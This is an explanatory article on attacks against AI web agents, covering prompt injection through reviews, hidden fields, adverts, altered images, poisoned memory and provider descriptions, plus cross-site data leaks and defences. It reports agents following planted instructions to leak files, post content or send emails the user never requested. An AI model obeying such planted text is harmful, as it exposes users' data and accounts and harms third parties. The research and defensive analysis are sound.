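# Attacks on AI web agents, the factual and social harms they cause, and how researchers measure them

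## What a web agent is and who can attack it

A web agent is a language model connected to a browser so that it can read pages and click, type and submit forms for a user. A language model on its own only produces text, but with a browser it can use that text to make a purchase, send an email or publish a post. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the security research, describes this as a shift from unsafe text to real harm.

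A web agent takes a request in ordinary language and works out the steps from the pages it visits. Programmers automated browsing before language models existed, but their scripts clicked through a fixed series of steps. Research environments for testing web agents existed by 2023, and consumer products followed. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) dates Anthropic's first release of computer control to October 2024, Perplexity's Comet to July 2025 and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas to October 2025. Comet and Atlas are agentic browsers, or browsers with a built-in web agent. Atlas stopped working on August 9, 2026, and OpenAI has since brought many of its features to an extension for Google's Chrome, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*.

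Travel planning is a standard use of web agents. Google's *The new era of browsing*, the launch post for Chrome's "auto browse" agent, gives the example of comparing hotel and flight costs across several dates. Suppose a user asks an agent to find and book a hotel in Lisbon for two nights in May, for under 150 euros a night with free cancellation.

### The four stages of the loop

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 research papers and 68 open-source projects and derives a common four-stage workflow from them.

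The agent begins by interpreting the user's goal. Some agents pass the user's words on unchanged, but in 85% of the projects a language model first turns them into a structured task with, for example, a city, two dates, a price limit and a cancellation rule. At this stage, the agent also has to decide what the user left unspecified, such as whether a room with a shared bathroom is acceptable.

Then the agent perceives the page, as the software around the model opens a booking site and converts its contents into a form the model can read. Next, the model plans by comparing the page with the goal and choosing an action, such as ticking the "free cancellation" filter. Most projects (73%) leave planning to a single decision-maker, while the rest divide planning, execution and checking among several roles. Finally, the agent acts, with software finding the filter on the page and clicking it. This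 software usually follows fixed rules, but in 16% of the projects a language model helps. The page changes, and the agent perceives it again.

A booking takes many such rounds, and nearly every one brings in text written by strangers to the user, so the model plans with both their text and the user's request in its input. Writing for Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) calls such a model inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

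### How a page reaches the model

*WebArena* (2023), an early set of test websites for agents, offered each page as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, uses the same three forms for its web tasks. HTML is the code that a site sends, which the browser holds as a tree of nested elements. The accessibility tree is a smaller version of that tree, which browsers maintain for screen readers. It lists each relevant element with its role (such as a link or text box), text and properties.

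Each way of representing a page has drawbacks. Page code is complete but bulky. Vardanyan shows a web form with one plain text field that takes more than 100 lines of code but only a few lines of accessibility tree. The tree depends on how carefully the site's developers labelled their buttons, and many did not. It can also fail to show that a dialog box covers a button. Screenshots preserve the layout, but the model has to click the right spot, and it often misses on a calendar whose days are 24 pixels wide. This is a problem for booking a hotel. In October 2025, Vardanyan watched Atlas struggle for minutes to pick a date, though he sells a competing product and could only infer that Atlas worked from screenshots. Some agents draw numbered boxes over the clickable elements so that the model can answer with a number, but on a calendar the boxes overlap and make the picture unreadable.

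The best form depends partly on the model. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared page code with the accessibility tree on a benchmark of office tasks. Stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 did better with the full code, while weaker open models often did worse with it.

The form in which an agent receives a page determines which text an attacker can use. Page code contains comments and hidden elements that the browser never displays. The accessibility tree can contain labels for screen readers that differ from the words on the screen. With either form, the agent may read text that the user cannot see on the page. If developers respond to stronger models by giving them full page code, more of this invisible text will reach the models.

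### The model and the harness

The harness is the software that passes the goal and the page to the model and turns the model's decisions into browser actions. People tend to be quicker to credit or blame the model for an agent's actions than the evidence justifies.

Wu and colleagues tested seven models in six open-source harness configurations against the same attacks, counting only tasks that the agent could perform when asked to. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, withstood 84% of the attacks in the Agent-E harness and 43% in Skyvern 2.0. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 withstood 75% in Agent-E and 78% in Skyvern 2.0, so it was less resistant than GPT-4o in the first harness and far more resistant in the second. A ranking of models from one harness therefore may not hold in another. Agent-E's resistance also came with less ability. Across all models, it could do 61% of the underlying tasks, compared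 with 85% for Skyvern 2.0.

Vendors put many of their safeguards in the harness too. In the Chrome design that Parker describes, a second model reviews each action the first one proposes. It receives only a summary of the action and none of the page's raw text, so a malicious page cannot influence it directly. The harness also asks for the user's approval on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, whatever the model has concluded. When such an agent declines to do something harmful, the refusal may come from these safeguards rather than from the first model.

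### What a logged-in session allows

After a user signs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, and the browser sends it back with each request. The site treats anyone who sends the cookie as the user until the session expires. Anthropic's desktop app can therefore offer to keep its built-in browser signed in by importing cookies from the user's ordinary browser, site by site.

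An agent working in the user's own browser inherits the user's signed-in sessions. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the Chrome agent can access the same sites as the user, including those the user is signed in to. The extension described in OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* may request permission during installation to read and change all the user's data on all websites, though by default the product asks before using each new site. A separate browser limits what the agent can access. The cloud browser described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* runs on a remote computer, has its own cookies and starts with none of the user's sign-ins. The user types passwords into a form that the model cannot see.

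Hiding the password gives limited protection because the sign-in persists for later tasks. While the session is live, neither the agent nor an attacker who can steer it needs the password. In the hotel case, the agent might be signed in to the booking site, where the user has stored a card, and to the user's email, where the confirmation will arrive. The same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data, does not stop an agent from opening and reading both.

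OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* described a logged-out mode that users could choose, in which the agent used no existing cookies and didn't log in to any account without specific approval. Most of what makes a logged-in session dangerous also makes the agent useful. In logged-out mode, the agent can still compare hotels in Lisbon, but it can't use the stored card or the loyalty discount.

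Current products compensate by asking the user to confirm some actions. OpenAI designs its agent to ask before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, and Google may hand the final payment step back to the user. These requests help the user catch a wrong price or date, but they do little if the agent has already discarded the best hotel because of something false it read, since the hotel on the confirmation screen looks reasonable.

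### Who can attack, and what they control

An agent's own user can be an attacker. Malicious use means that the user asks the agent to do something harmful, such as filling a rival hotel's page with invented complaints. The user writes the goal, owns the accounts and answers the confirmation requests, so those requests offer no protection against malicious use.

A site owner controls everything on the site, including the code, the visible text, the order of the search results, the form fields, and what a button does when the agent clicks it. But the owner of a fake booking site lacks visitors, and the attack cannot start until the agent arrives.

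Someone who posts a review controls only a few sentences in a box on someone else's page and cannot move a button or add a form field. But agents already visit that page, and users already trust it. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* advises people to start with trusted sites and to avoid unfamiliar ones or those with content from unknown users. A large hotel-booking site is both trusted and full of content from unknown users. A hotelier who lists rooms there is in much the same position as a reviewer, controlling only a description and some photographs.

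Advertisers, and the suppliers of widgets such as chat boxes and maps, fall in between. They typically control a frame, a small page embedded in someone else's page, where they can put working buttons and forms as well as text. One advertisement can also appear on thousands of sites. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, assume that an attacker can use either their own malicious site or a compromised widget or advertisement on an honest page. Frames are easier to filter out because the browser knows which site each one came from. Parker describes a design in which Chrome withholds frames unrelated to the task from the model. That filter would not remove a review, which normally arrives as part of the booking site's own page.

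Deng and colleagues extend the list to attackers who corrupt an agent's stored memory, its other tools, the model itself or the messages it exchanges with other agents. For a web agent making a booking, the main division is between the user and the web, because the user reaches the agent through the goal and everyone else reaches it through the page. An agent's resistance to attacks from one is poor evidence that it resists attacks from the other. In the harness study by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 3% of the harmful requests that came from the user, but 36% of the unsafe actions in the prompt-injection tasks. Qwen3-VL-30B, one of the small open models, showed the reverse pattern, carrying out 58% of the harmful requests and 28% of the unsafe actions.

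### Attacks and harms

An attack is a way of getting the agent to do something, while a harm is something bad that happens to somebody. Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their AgentBait experiments, which test all 20 combinations of five kinds of lure, such as false urgency or a promised reward, and four attacker goals, such as a download or a bank card number. An attack can achieve one of these goals without causing harm, for example if it obtains the number of an expired card and nobody loses any money.

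Harm can also occur without an attacker. Google warns that its agent may click the wrong button or buy something without permission. In the harness study, Wu and colleagues left some test pages without any injected instruction or deceptive wording, and agents still took the unsafe action, for example by filling in a credit-card field that did not belong on a course-selection form. With the harness SeeAct, this happened on 50% of such pages in the prompt-injection set, about as often as on the pages with attack text. The agent's behaviour cannot show whether the person who added the field meant to steal card numbers or just built a bad form.

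Much of this research measures harm to the user's money, data or device, but attacks can also cause factual and social harm. Factual harm occurs when someone receives, or acts on, a false or unsupported claim because of what the agent read. Social harm is harm to people or groups other than the agent's user, for example through published misinformation, harassment or spam.

The same kind of attack can cause factual or social harm. For example, a reviewer on the booking site could plant instructions for agents that read the page. If an agent follows instructions to report that a rival hotel has closed, the user gets a false answer and books elsewhere, which is a factual harm. If it follows instructions to post a complaint about the rival from the user's account, the rival and its future guests suffer, which is a social harm. An agent can also give the same false answer without any planted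 instructions if it believes a review that says the rival has closed.

The two harms can overlap. An agent that reads the false claim and repeats it in a public travel forum misleads the forum's readers, who are people other than the user. It also posts in the user's name, and Anthropic holds the user responsible for anything its agent publishes.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. This rate doesn't measure the resulting harm, and it depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose. Anthropic reports a rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 in its Chrome extension, tested against an internal collection of techniques known to be effective. Wu and colleagues measured a rate of 16.7% for prompt injection against another Anthropic agent, Claude Computer Use running the smaller Haiku 4.5. They excluded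 attacks that failed only because the agent lacked the skill to carry them out. The two tests used different models, harnesses and attacks, so the two-hundredfold gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

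## Instructions hidden in web content

Indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads, also affects systems without a browser. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, gives the example of a company that uses a language model to score CVs. One applicant adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The applicant has no access to the company's system, but the model receives the text because it has to read every CV.

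### Direct injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker is the person talking to the model. Developers usually put their own instructions before the user's text, and a user can write text that overrides those instructions or gets the model to reveal them. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, often by describing a fictional situation in which no restrictions apply. A planted review could contain a jailbreak, but it often doesn't need one. The user never asked the agent to open the attacker's link or post a comment, but these are ordinary actions for a web agent, so the model has no reason to refuse them.

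The wording of an instruction doesn't show whether it is an injection. A booking site may tell visitors to choose their dates before searching, and an agent has to follow that instruction to complete the search. Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) point out in *EIA* that agents rely on such labels and explanatory text to navigate a page. An injection can look the same, but it serves the attacker's goal instead of the user's.

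The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when most known attackers were the chatbot's own users. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, along with code-completion tools and applications they built themselves. Bing Chat could read the page open in the Edge browser, and instructions on that page affected it even when the user couldn't see them.

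Greshake and colleagues also described how injections reach a model. An attacker can put an instruction on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or send it in an email. An attacker can also trick users into delivering the instruction themselves, for example by adding it to text that people copy from a website and paste into a chatbot. Although the pasted instruction arrives in the user's own message, as a direct injection would, the attack is indirect because a third party wrote the instruction and the user doesn't know it is there.

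### One injection in the hotel booking

Suppose a rival hotelier posts a review on the page of the Lisbon hotel that best fits the user's request. The rival disguises the review as a notice from the booking site that the page is out of date, and points to a supposedly newer page that the rival controls.

The attacker has no influence while the agent interprets the goal, since the agent hasn't opened the page yet. When the agent perceives the page, the harness passes the attacker's review to the model along with the room descriptions, prices and cancellation terms. A person would see a box of guest reviews and wonder why one of them sounds like the site's management, but the model may have little more than the words to go on.

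At the planning stage, the model looks for a step toward completing the booking. If it treats the notice as information about the site, opening the newer page seems to be such a step. The harness then clicks the link, which is a valid action. In the next round, the agent reads a page that the hotelier controls completely and can use to request the user's name, dates and card number.

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of redirection on Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent. A comment disguised as a system note made the agent leave the page it was meant to summarise and go to the BBC's website. The researchers call such text "task-aligned" because it seems to help with the user's task and contains no instruction to abandon it. Operator was less likely to warn the user about a possible injection, or to ask for confirmation, when the text was worded as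 a recommendation rather than an order.

### What each carrier requires

An injection's carrier is the part of a page or system that holds the attacker's content. Carriers differ in how much the attacker must control and in which agents they can reach.

| Carrier | What the attacker needs | Which agents it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Visible comment or review | An account on a site that agents visit | Any agent that reads the comments |
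| Hidden text | Control of a page's code or of a document | Agents that read the underlying code or text |
| Form field | Control of a site's code, or of a code library the site uses | Agents that use page code to choose where to type |
| Advertisement | Money for an advertising slot | Agents whose harness does not filter out adverts |
| Text in an image | Permission to upload a picture | Agents that process images |
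| Altered pixels | Permission to upload a picture, plus a copy of the model and the agent's code | Agents that process images and use that model or a similar one |
| Stored memory | Text on one site and a later task on a related subject | Agents that keep records of past sessions |
| Provider's description | A product or service to list | Assistants that compare offers |

### Comments and reviews

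Shapira and colleagues built a travel website, posted malicious comments and images on it, and asked four agents to summarise or analyse the page. The damage depended on what each agent could access. Do Browser, an extension that works in the user's own browser, joined a video call with the camera on and posted a confession of theft to a Twitter test account. Browser Use, which opens a fresh browser on the user's computer, had none of the user's logins but sent a local file to the attacker. OpenOperator ran on a remote machine without access to the user's logins or files, and an instruction written in an image made it reload the page until it crashed. Operator described New York City instead of the cities on the page.

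The researchers ran Browser Use with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 trials for each combination of model and malicious action. Attacks that redirected or disabled the agent succeeded in 90–100% of trials, and attacks that stole files or posted on social media succeeded in 80–100%. These models are now old. The researchers also sometimes reworded an attack to suit a model, so the rates are not for a single fixed comment. They report only individual demonstrations for Operator. Making Operator post a comment was much harder unless the user had told it to handle the whole task alone.

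### Form fields on a compromised site

Liao and colleagues studied an attacker with far more control, such as a dishonest developer or someone who has tampered with a code library the site uses. The attacker adds an invisible copy of a real form field, labeled with an instruction to type there. A script sends the attacker whatever the agent types and removes the field, and the agent carries on with its task.

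In 2024, the researchers tested this attack on saved versions of real websites, using the SeeAct harness and 177 steps involving personal details. With GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, the attack captured a detail in up to 70% of steps when the copied field was just above the real one. The average for the same kind of copy across all eight positions tested was 38%.

Smaller models leaked less, and Liao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. However, some of the difference is probably due to capability failure, where an attack fails because the agent cannot perform the action even when asked to. Without an attack, the weakest model completed only 10% of the steps correctly, compared with 78% for GPT-4V.

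A user's full request could reveal where and when they are travelling, but the invisible field never captured it. SeeAct first decides what to type from a screenshot, then uses the page code to find the field. The screenshot did not show the invisible field, so the attack could change where the agent typed but not what it typed. When the researchers made the injected text faintly visible, GPT-4V leaked the full request in up to 16% of steps.

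The 16% success rate for stealing the user's request is arguably more important than the 70% rate for stealing form data. As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, someone who controls a site's code can already steal what people type into its forms with an ordinary script. The user's request to the agent is not normally on the page, so stealing it requires an attack on the agent.

### Advertisements

In *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker could use only what an advertiser can buy, which was a static advert with text and a link. The advert was worded as if it were blocking the page and had a button to close it, but the button led to the attacker's site. The advert included an instruction to the agent, but the attack is close to deceptive design because it depended on a mislabelled button.

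The researchers tested the advert on VisualWebArena, a set of test websites for agents that process images. GPT-4o clicked it in 73–94% of tasks, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 in 31–67%, depending on how the harness presented the page. For example, Claude 3.5 clicked in 31% of tasks when it received only the accessibility tree and in 67% when it also received a screenshot. The success rate was still about 50% when the researchers added warnings written with knowledge of the attack.

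Wang and colleagues measured clicks on the adverts, but not any resulting loss of money or data. They argue that the rest of an attack would be easier because the attacker controls the next page. The agents often recovered after clicking, and in most configurations the advert only slightly reduced the number of original tasks they completed. Wang and colleagues also served the adverts themselves, so no advertising company had a chance to reject them.

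### Altered pixels

An attacker can also change a model's choice by altering an image so slightly that a person sees an ordinary photograph. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* that an earlier attack of this type, WebInject, requires control of the entire page. Their own attack, WebMirage, changes only one picture in a listing, such as a photograph of a hotel room.

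The attacker searches for a change to the picture, δ, that solves the following problem:

minimise over δ: the average of −log P(click on the attacker's listing), with |δ| ≤ 16/255 for every pixel value

P is the probability that the model outputs the text that the harness turns into a click on that listing. The average covers many versions of the page, with the picture in different positions and next to different hotels, because the attacker can't know which hotels will appear beside it. The limit of 16/255, about 6% of the full brightness range, helps keep the picture looking the same. To do the calculation, the attacker needs the model's internal parameters and the agent's code, which are available for open models.

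Han and colleagues tested six such models on 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a test shop. They used only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different listing before the attack. On average, the altered picture made the agent choose the attacker's listing 91.9% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the best of three earlier attacks they adapted. One of the three, based on the written instructions from Liao and colleagues, succeeded in 5–10% of cases. On accommodation sites with the SeeAct harness, WebMirage succeeded in 92–97% of cases, depending on the model.

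SeeAct usually kept to its choice until the end of the task, completing the resulting purchase, booking or other selection in 86.9% of attacked tasks across all the public websites. But the researchers measured the headline rates on page arrangements they had also used to calculate the changes to the pictures. They also inserted the pictures in their own browser, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes would survive a real site's image processing.

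WebMirage does not fit the definition of indirect prompt injection well because the picture contains no instruction. It also differs from ordinary deceptive design because the picture would not mislead a person.

### Injections stored in memory

Some agents save records of past sessions and add relevant ones to the model's input when a new task begins. An injection in such a record can affect the agent before it opens any page. Greshake and colleagues foresaw this in 2023. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested an attack of this kind that starts with a single web page.

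In one example, a seller hides instructions in a product page for games accessories. The agent buys what the user wants and saves the page's text with the rest of the session. Days later, the user asks it to research games on Reddit. The agent retrieves the shopping session because it concerns games, follows the seller's instructions and posts a favourable review. Restricting the agent to the site it needs for each task would not prevent this, because the second task requires access to Reddit.

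Zou and colleagues tested about 280 pairs of tasks, with the two tasks in each pair on different websites. They counted an attack as successful if the agent opened a web address chosen by the attacker, which would trigger an unwanted purchase or review. The highest success rates were 32.5% for GPT-5-mini and 23.4% for GPT-5.2. Both came from instructions that applied when the agent ran into difficulties, which the researchers created by dropping 40% of its clicks, reversing its scrolling and scrambling the text it typed.

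Without these faults, the same instructions succeeded in only 3.6% of cases for GPT-5-mini and 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that struggling agents are easier to manipulate. That may be right, but they also raised the step limit from 15 to 37 when they introduced the faults, which gave the agents more opportunities to follow the instructions. Even without faults, instructions posing as an urgent system message succeeded in 22.3% of cases for GPT-5.2, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5-mini.

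All these rates assume the attack has already entered the agent's memory. The researchers constructed the saved sessions themselves and matched tasks by subject so that an agent would plausibly retrieve the sessions. A real attacker would need the agent to visit the page, save it and later retrieve it for a suitable task. However, one saved session could affect many later tasks.

### Descriptions written by a provider

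An assistant comparing hotels has to read descriptions that the hotels write themselves. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that add instructions to the text about their own offer. The instructions tell the assistant to promote the offer, relate it to what the assistant knows about the user and propose help with the next steps. The provider needs no information about the user because the assistant adds it to the promotion.

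The researchers used GPT-5 as the assistant and language models, including GPT-5, as simulated users. In three test environments, the instructions raised the simulated users' approval rate for the provider's offer by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points compared with a neutral description. The offer always met the user's basic requirements, and the instructions did not change any facts about it. The experiment doesn't show how often real people would agree, and the assistants made recommendations rather than operating a browser.

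For the Lisbon booking, an assistant could truthfully say that one hotel has the quiet rooms the user prefers, but give less attention to a cheaper hotel that also has them.

### Why it may be impossible to remove injection completely

Prompt injection may be impossible to eliminate because language models receive instructions and data in a single stream. In a similar attack on databases, called SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands in a form field. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and user input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation because they only predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Developers can label some of the text as data or train the model to give it less authority, but the underlying technology does not make that distinction.

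Useful agents also have to read untrusted content. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) notes that an agent may meet malicious instructions in an effectively unbounded number of places, including emails, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages. Keeping the agent on trusted sites only partly protects it when those sites publish strangers' reviews. Telling it to ignore every instruction on a page would also make it ignore labels and explanations it needs to do its work.

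The least certain step in the argument is that no amount of training can make a model separate harmful instructions from legitimate ones every time. David C notes that attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, which is a good reason to distrust filters that look for known phrases. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent in Atlas, and it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or outside reports. In one test, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

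OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks but expects attackers to keep adapting. Future models won't necessarily have the same weakness. A different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart, although it would still have to use some directions from web pages.

On December 8, 2025, David C wrote for the NCSC that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. Two weeks later, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams against people. Neither statement implies that attacks will usually succeed. OpenAI says it can keep reducing the risk, though its post gives no attack success rates from before or after the retraining.

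### Limiting the damage without perfect separation

Even if a model follows an attacker's instructions, it can do only what the harness and the browser allow. David C compares such a model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. He recommends fixed rules outside the model that restrict its actions regardless of what it has read. He also likes the principle, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

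Under this principle, once the hotel-booking agent had read a guest's review, it could do only what that guest could do. It could not use the user's card or open the user's email. Applied strictly, the principle would also prevent the booking, because the agent can't choose a hotel without reading text from other people. A practical version might let the agent pay only after the user approves a specific hotel, price and dates.

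Limits on an agent's powers protect money and accounts better than they protect the accuracy of what it tells the user. An agent that can only read pages and report back may still repeat a hidden instruction's false claim that a hotel has closed. A provider's instructions can also change a recommendation without giving the assistant any new permissions. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't accept the risk that remains after setting these limits.

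## How one website reaches another through the agent

An injected instruction can do far more damage if the agent carries it out on other websites. In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy gives a malicious page little access to other sites. Two pages have the same origin when their scheme (such as http or https), hostname and port number all match. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that dropping the "www" from a hostname or switching from http to https changes the origin.

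The policy dates from 1995, according to a University of Washington news article. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist there, recalls in the article that just visiting a bad website in the 1990s could expose a person to an attack, whereas people can now safely visit almost any site. A malicious site can still show its visitors false information or ask for their passwords, but it can't read a bank page open in another tab. The policy restricts only scripts, the programs that web pages run in the browser, so a user can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another.

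A web agent can read and type on many sites, as a user does, but it works automatically and may follow instructions it finds on a page.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

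Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) explain why the obvious fixes fail. Restricting the compiler to the user's own directory would stop users from putting output elsewhere when they have good reason to. Blocking writes to the billing file would leave any other sensitive files in the directory unprotected. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence to write in the system directory.

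A web agent usually has only the user's authority, but it can receive instructions from both the user and the page. Suppose the user asks the agent to look up a loyalty number in their email, and then to check a Lisbon hotel's own website:

1. The agent opens the email site, where the user is signed in, and the text of the email enters the chat.
2. The agent opens the hotel's website, which contains an injected instruction to copy details from the email into an enquiry form.
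3. The agent fills in the form and submits it, and the hotel receives the details.

The same-origin policy did not apply because no script on the hotel's website read the email. The agent can carry commands between sites in the same way. Instructions on the hotel's website might direct the agent to open the booking site and cancel a reservation at a rival hotel. The booking site would receive what looks like an ordinary request from a signed-in customer.

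### Four trust zones and four violations

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, divides an agentic browser and its surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context contains the conversation and whatever the agent has read. The third-party servers typically run the language model, so the model's provider also receives the chat's contents. The browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and documents.

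Data can cross between these zones in four ways that Trail of Bits counts as violations:

- **Injection:** untrusted content enters the chat.
- **Context in:** private data from a website enters the chat.
- **Reverse context in:** data from the chat changes the user's state on a website or in the browser, for example by logging the user in or adding to the browsing history.
- **Context out:** data from the chat leaves in a request to the external network.

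Most of these violations are also things that users want an agent to do. An agent can't summarise a page without bringing a stranger's text into the chat, and it can't find an emailed booking confirmation without reading the user's email. The harm depends on which violations an attacker can combine.

| Result | Violations combined | What Trail of Bits demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Injection | The agent said that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
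| Leaked chat content | Injection and context out | The agent put data from the chat into a web address and opened it |
| Leaked account data | Injection, context in and context out | The agent took data from a site where the user was signed in and sent it out |
| Login to the wrong account | Injection and reverse context in | The agent opened a sign-in link and logged the user in to the attacker's account |

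The false claim about Gagarin came from a document on the code-sharing site GitHub. The document also contained an instruction for the agent to describe it as harmless if the user asked for a summary, so the user would have had little reason to suspect it. A login to the wrong account is dangerous because a user who believes the account is their own might save a card number or write private messages there, and the attacker can read them.

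Private data can also enter the chat from a web search. Trail of Bits had an agent search for nearby restaurants, work out the user's city from the personalised results, and send the city to the attacker.

Trail of Bits tested several agentic browsers and showed that the attacks worked on real products, but it gives no success rates. It also does not name the browsers, because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure, so outsiders can't tell whether the vendors have since fixed the problems.

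### Cross-site scripting and request forgery

Trail of Bits compares these attacks with two older ones. One is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a malicious script into a page on a site the victim trusts. The script runs with that site's origin, so the same-origin policy lets it read the site's data. In the "reflected" form, the script is usually in a link, and the site copies it into the page when the victim opens the link. In the "persistent" form, the site stores the script, perhaps in a comment, and delivers it to everyone who views the page.

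The false information and the leaked chat content resemble the reflected form. In an example of the persistent form, Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary of their Instagram page or latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and sent them to the attacker.

In cross-site request forgery, a malicious site makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is signed in. The browser attaches the visitor's cookie, so the other site treats the request as genuine. Trail of Bits calls its theft of account data through an agent "functionally identical" to request forgery because the agent also reuses the user's cookies. But an agent can read the other site's reply and pass it on, while in an ordinary forgery the same-origin policy normally stops the malicious site from reading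 the reply.

Defences against older cross-site attacks don't work as well when an agent is browsing. Websites prevent cross-site scripting by filtering out code or converting it to harmless text, but a prompt injection is already ordinary text. They often prevent request forgery by putting a secret value that other sites can't read in their own forms, but an agent that opens the real form submits that value too.

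### Tests on seven agentic browsers

In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how seven agentic browsers treat content from different sites (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They built simple pages about a fictional person called Alice. On the main page they wrote that she likes cats, and in an embedded frame from another site they wrote that she likes horses. If they asked an agent about the main page and its answer mentioned horses, it had read the frame. They also tested whether each agent could type into a form and whether it would follow instructions on a page. They recorded a capability as present after one success, and tried at least three times before recording it as absent.

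| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Types when the user asks | Followed instructions on the test page |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas without agent mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo AI, Edge with Copilot and Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

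Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Copilot was the only agent that freely read several open tabs from different sites, but it couldn't type on any of them, which limits what an attacker could do with that access.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated complete data theft only on Atlas. Their malicious page contained a frame from another site and a form that submitted itself. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed the page's instructions, included the frame's contents in the summary and typed it into the form. The attack also worked in reverse, with a malicious frame taking data from the page around it. This version is more worrying because sensitive sites often refuse to load inside a frame, or load without the user's login, but a malicious advertisement could be in a frame on a page where the user is already signed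 in.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The researchers had used a simplified injection on their own test pages. Their demonstration shows that Atlas, which OpenAI has since discontinued, could carry data from one origin to another, but not how often a realistic injection would have made it do so.

For Gemini, Claude and Comet, the researchers found only preconditions for the attack, meaning capabilities it needs. All three could read a frame from another site and type into a form, but they refused to follow the instructions on the test page. Claude did follow a frame's instructions to change the surrounding page, but only after the user confirmed the action in the chat. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue, plausibly, that a more sophisticated injection might succeed where their simple one failed, but their tests don't show this.

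Wang and colleagues later supplied some of the missing evidence for Comet. They had agents handle private data on imitation sites, such as banks and airlines, then visit imitation social media pages and forms containing injections. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. By a tally of their published results, Comet running Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked the data in 92 of 150 attempts, and Atlas running GPT-5.5 in 99 of 150. The data was already in the chat, so these attacks do not show that Comet would have stolen it from a frame.

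Data can also leak without an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page and write the summary in a text box on that page. When the page contained a frame from another site, the frame's private data ended up in the text box every time. Without an injection, the researchers saw no leaks when the private data was on a separate page the agent had visited earlier.

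Chat memory can also mix content from different sites. Comet correctly listed animals that Alice liked by combining information from several pages used earlier in the tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that an agent might remember a false phone number from a fake bank site and later give it to the user as the bank's real number. This attack would not need an injection, but they did not carry it out.

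### A same-origin rule for agents

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. For each chat, the browser would list the origin of every page the agent loads and count each attached file as a separate origin. The number of origins on the list would determine which requests the agent could make.

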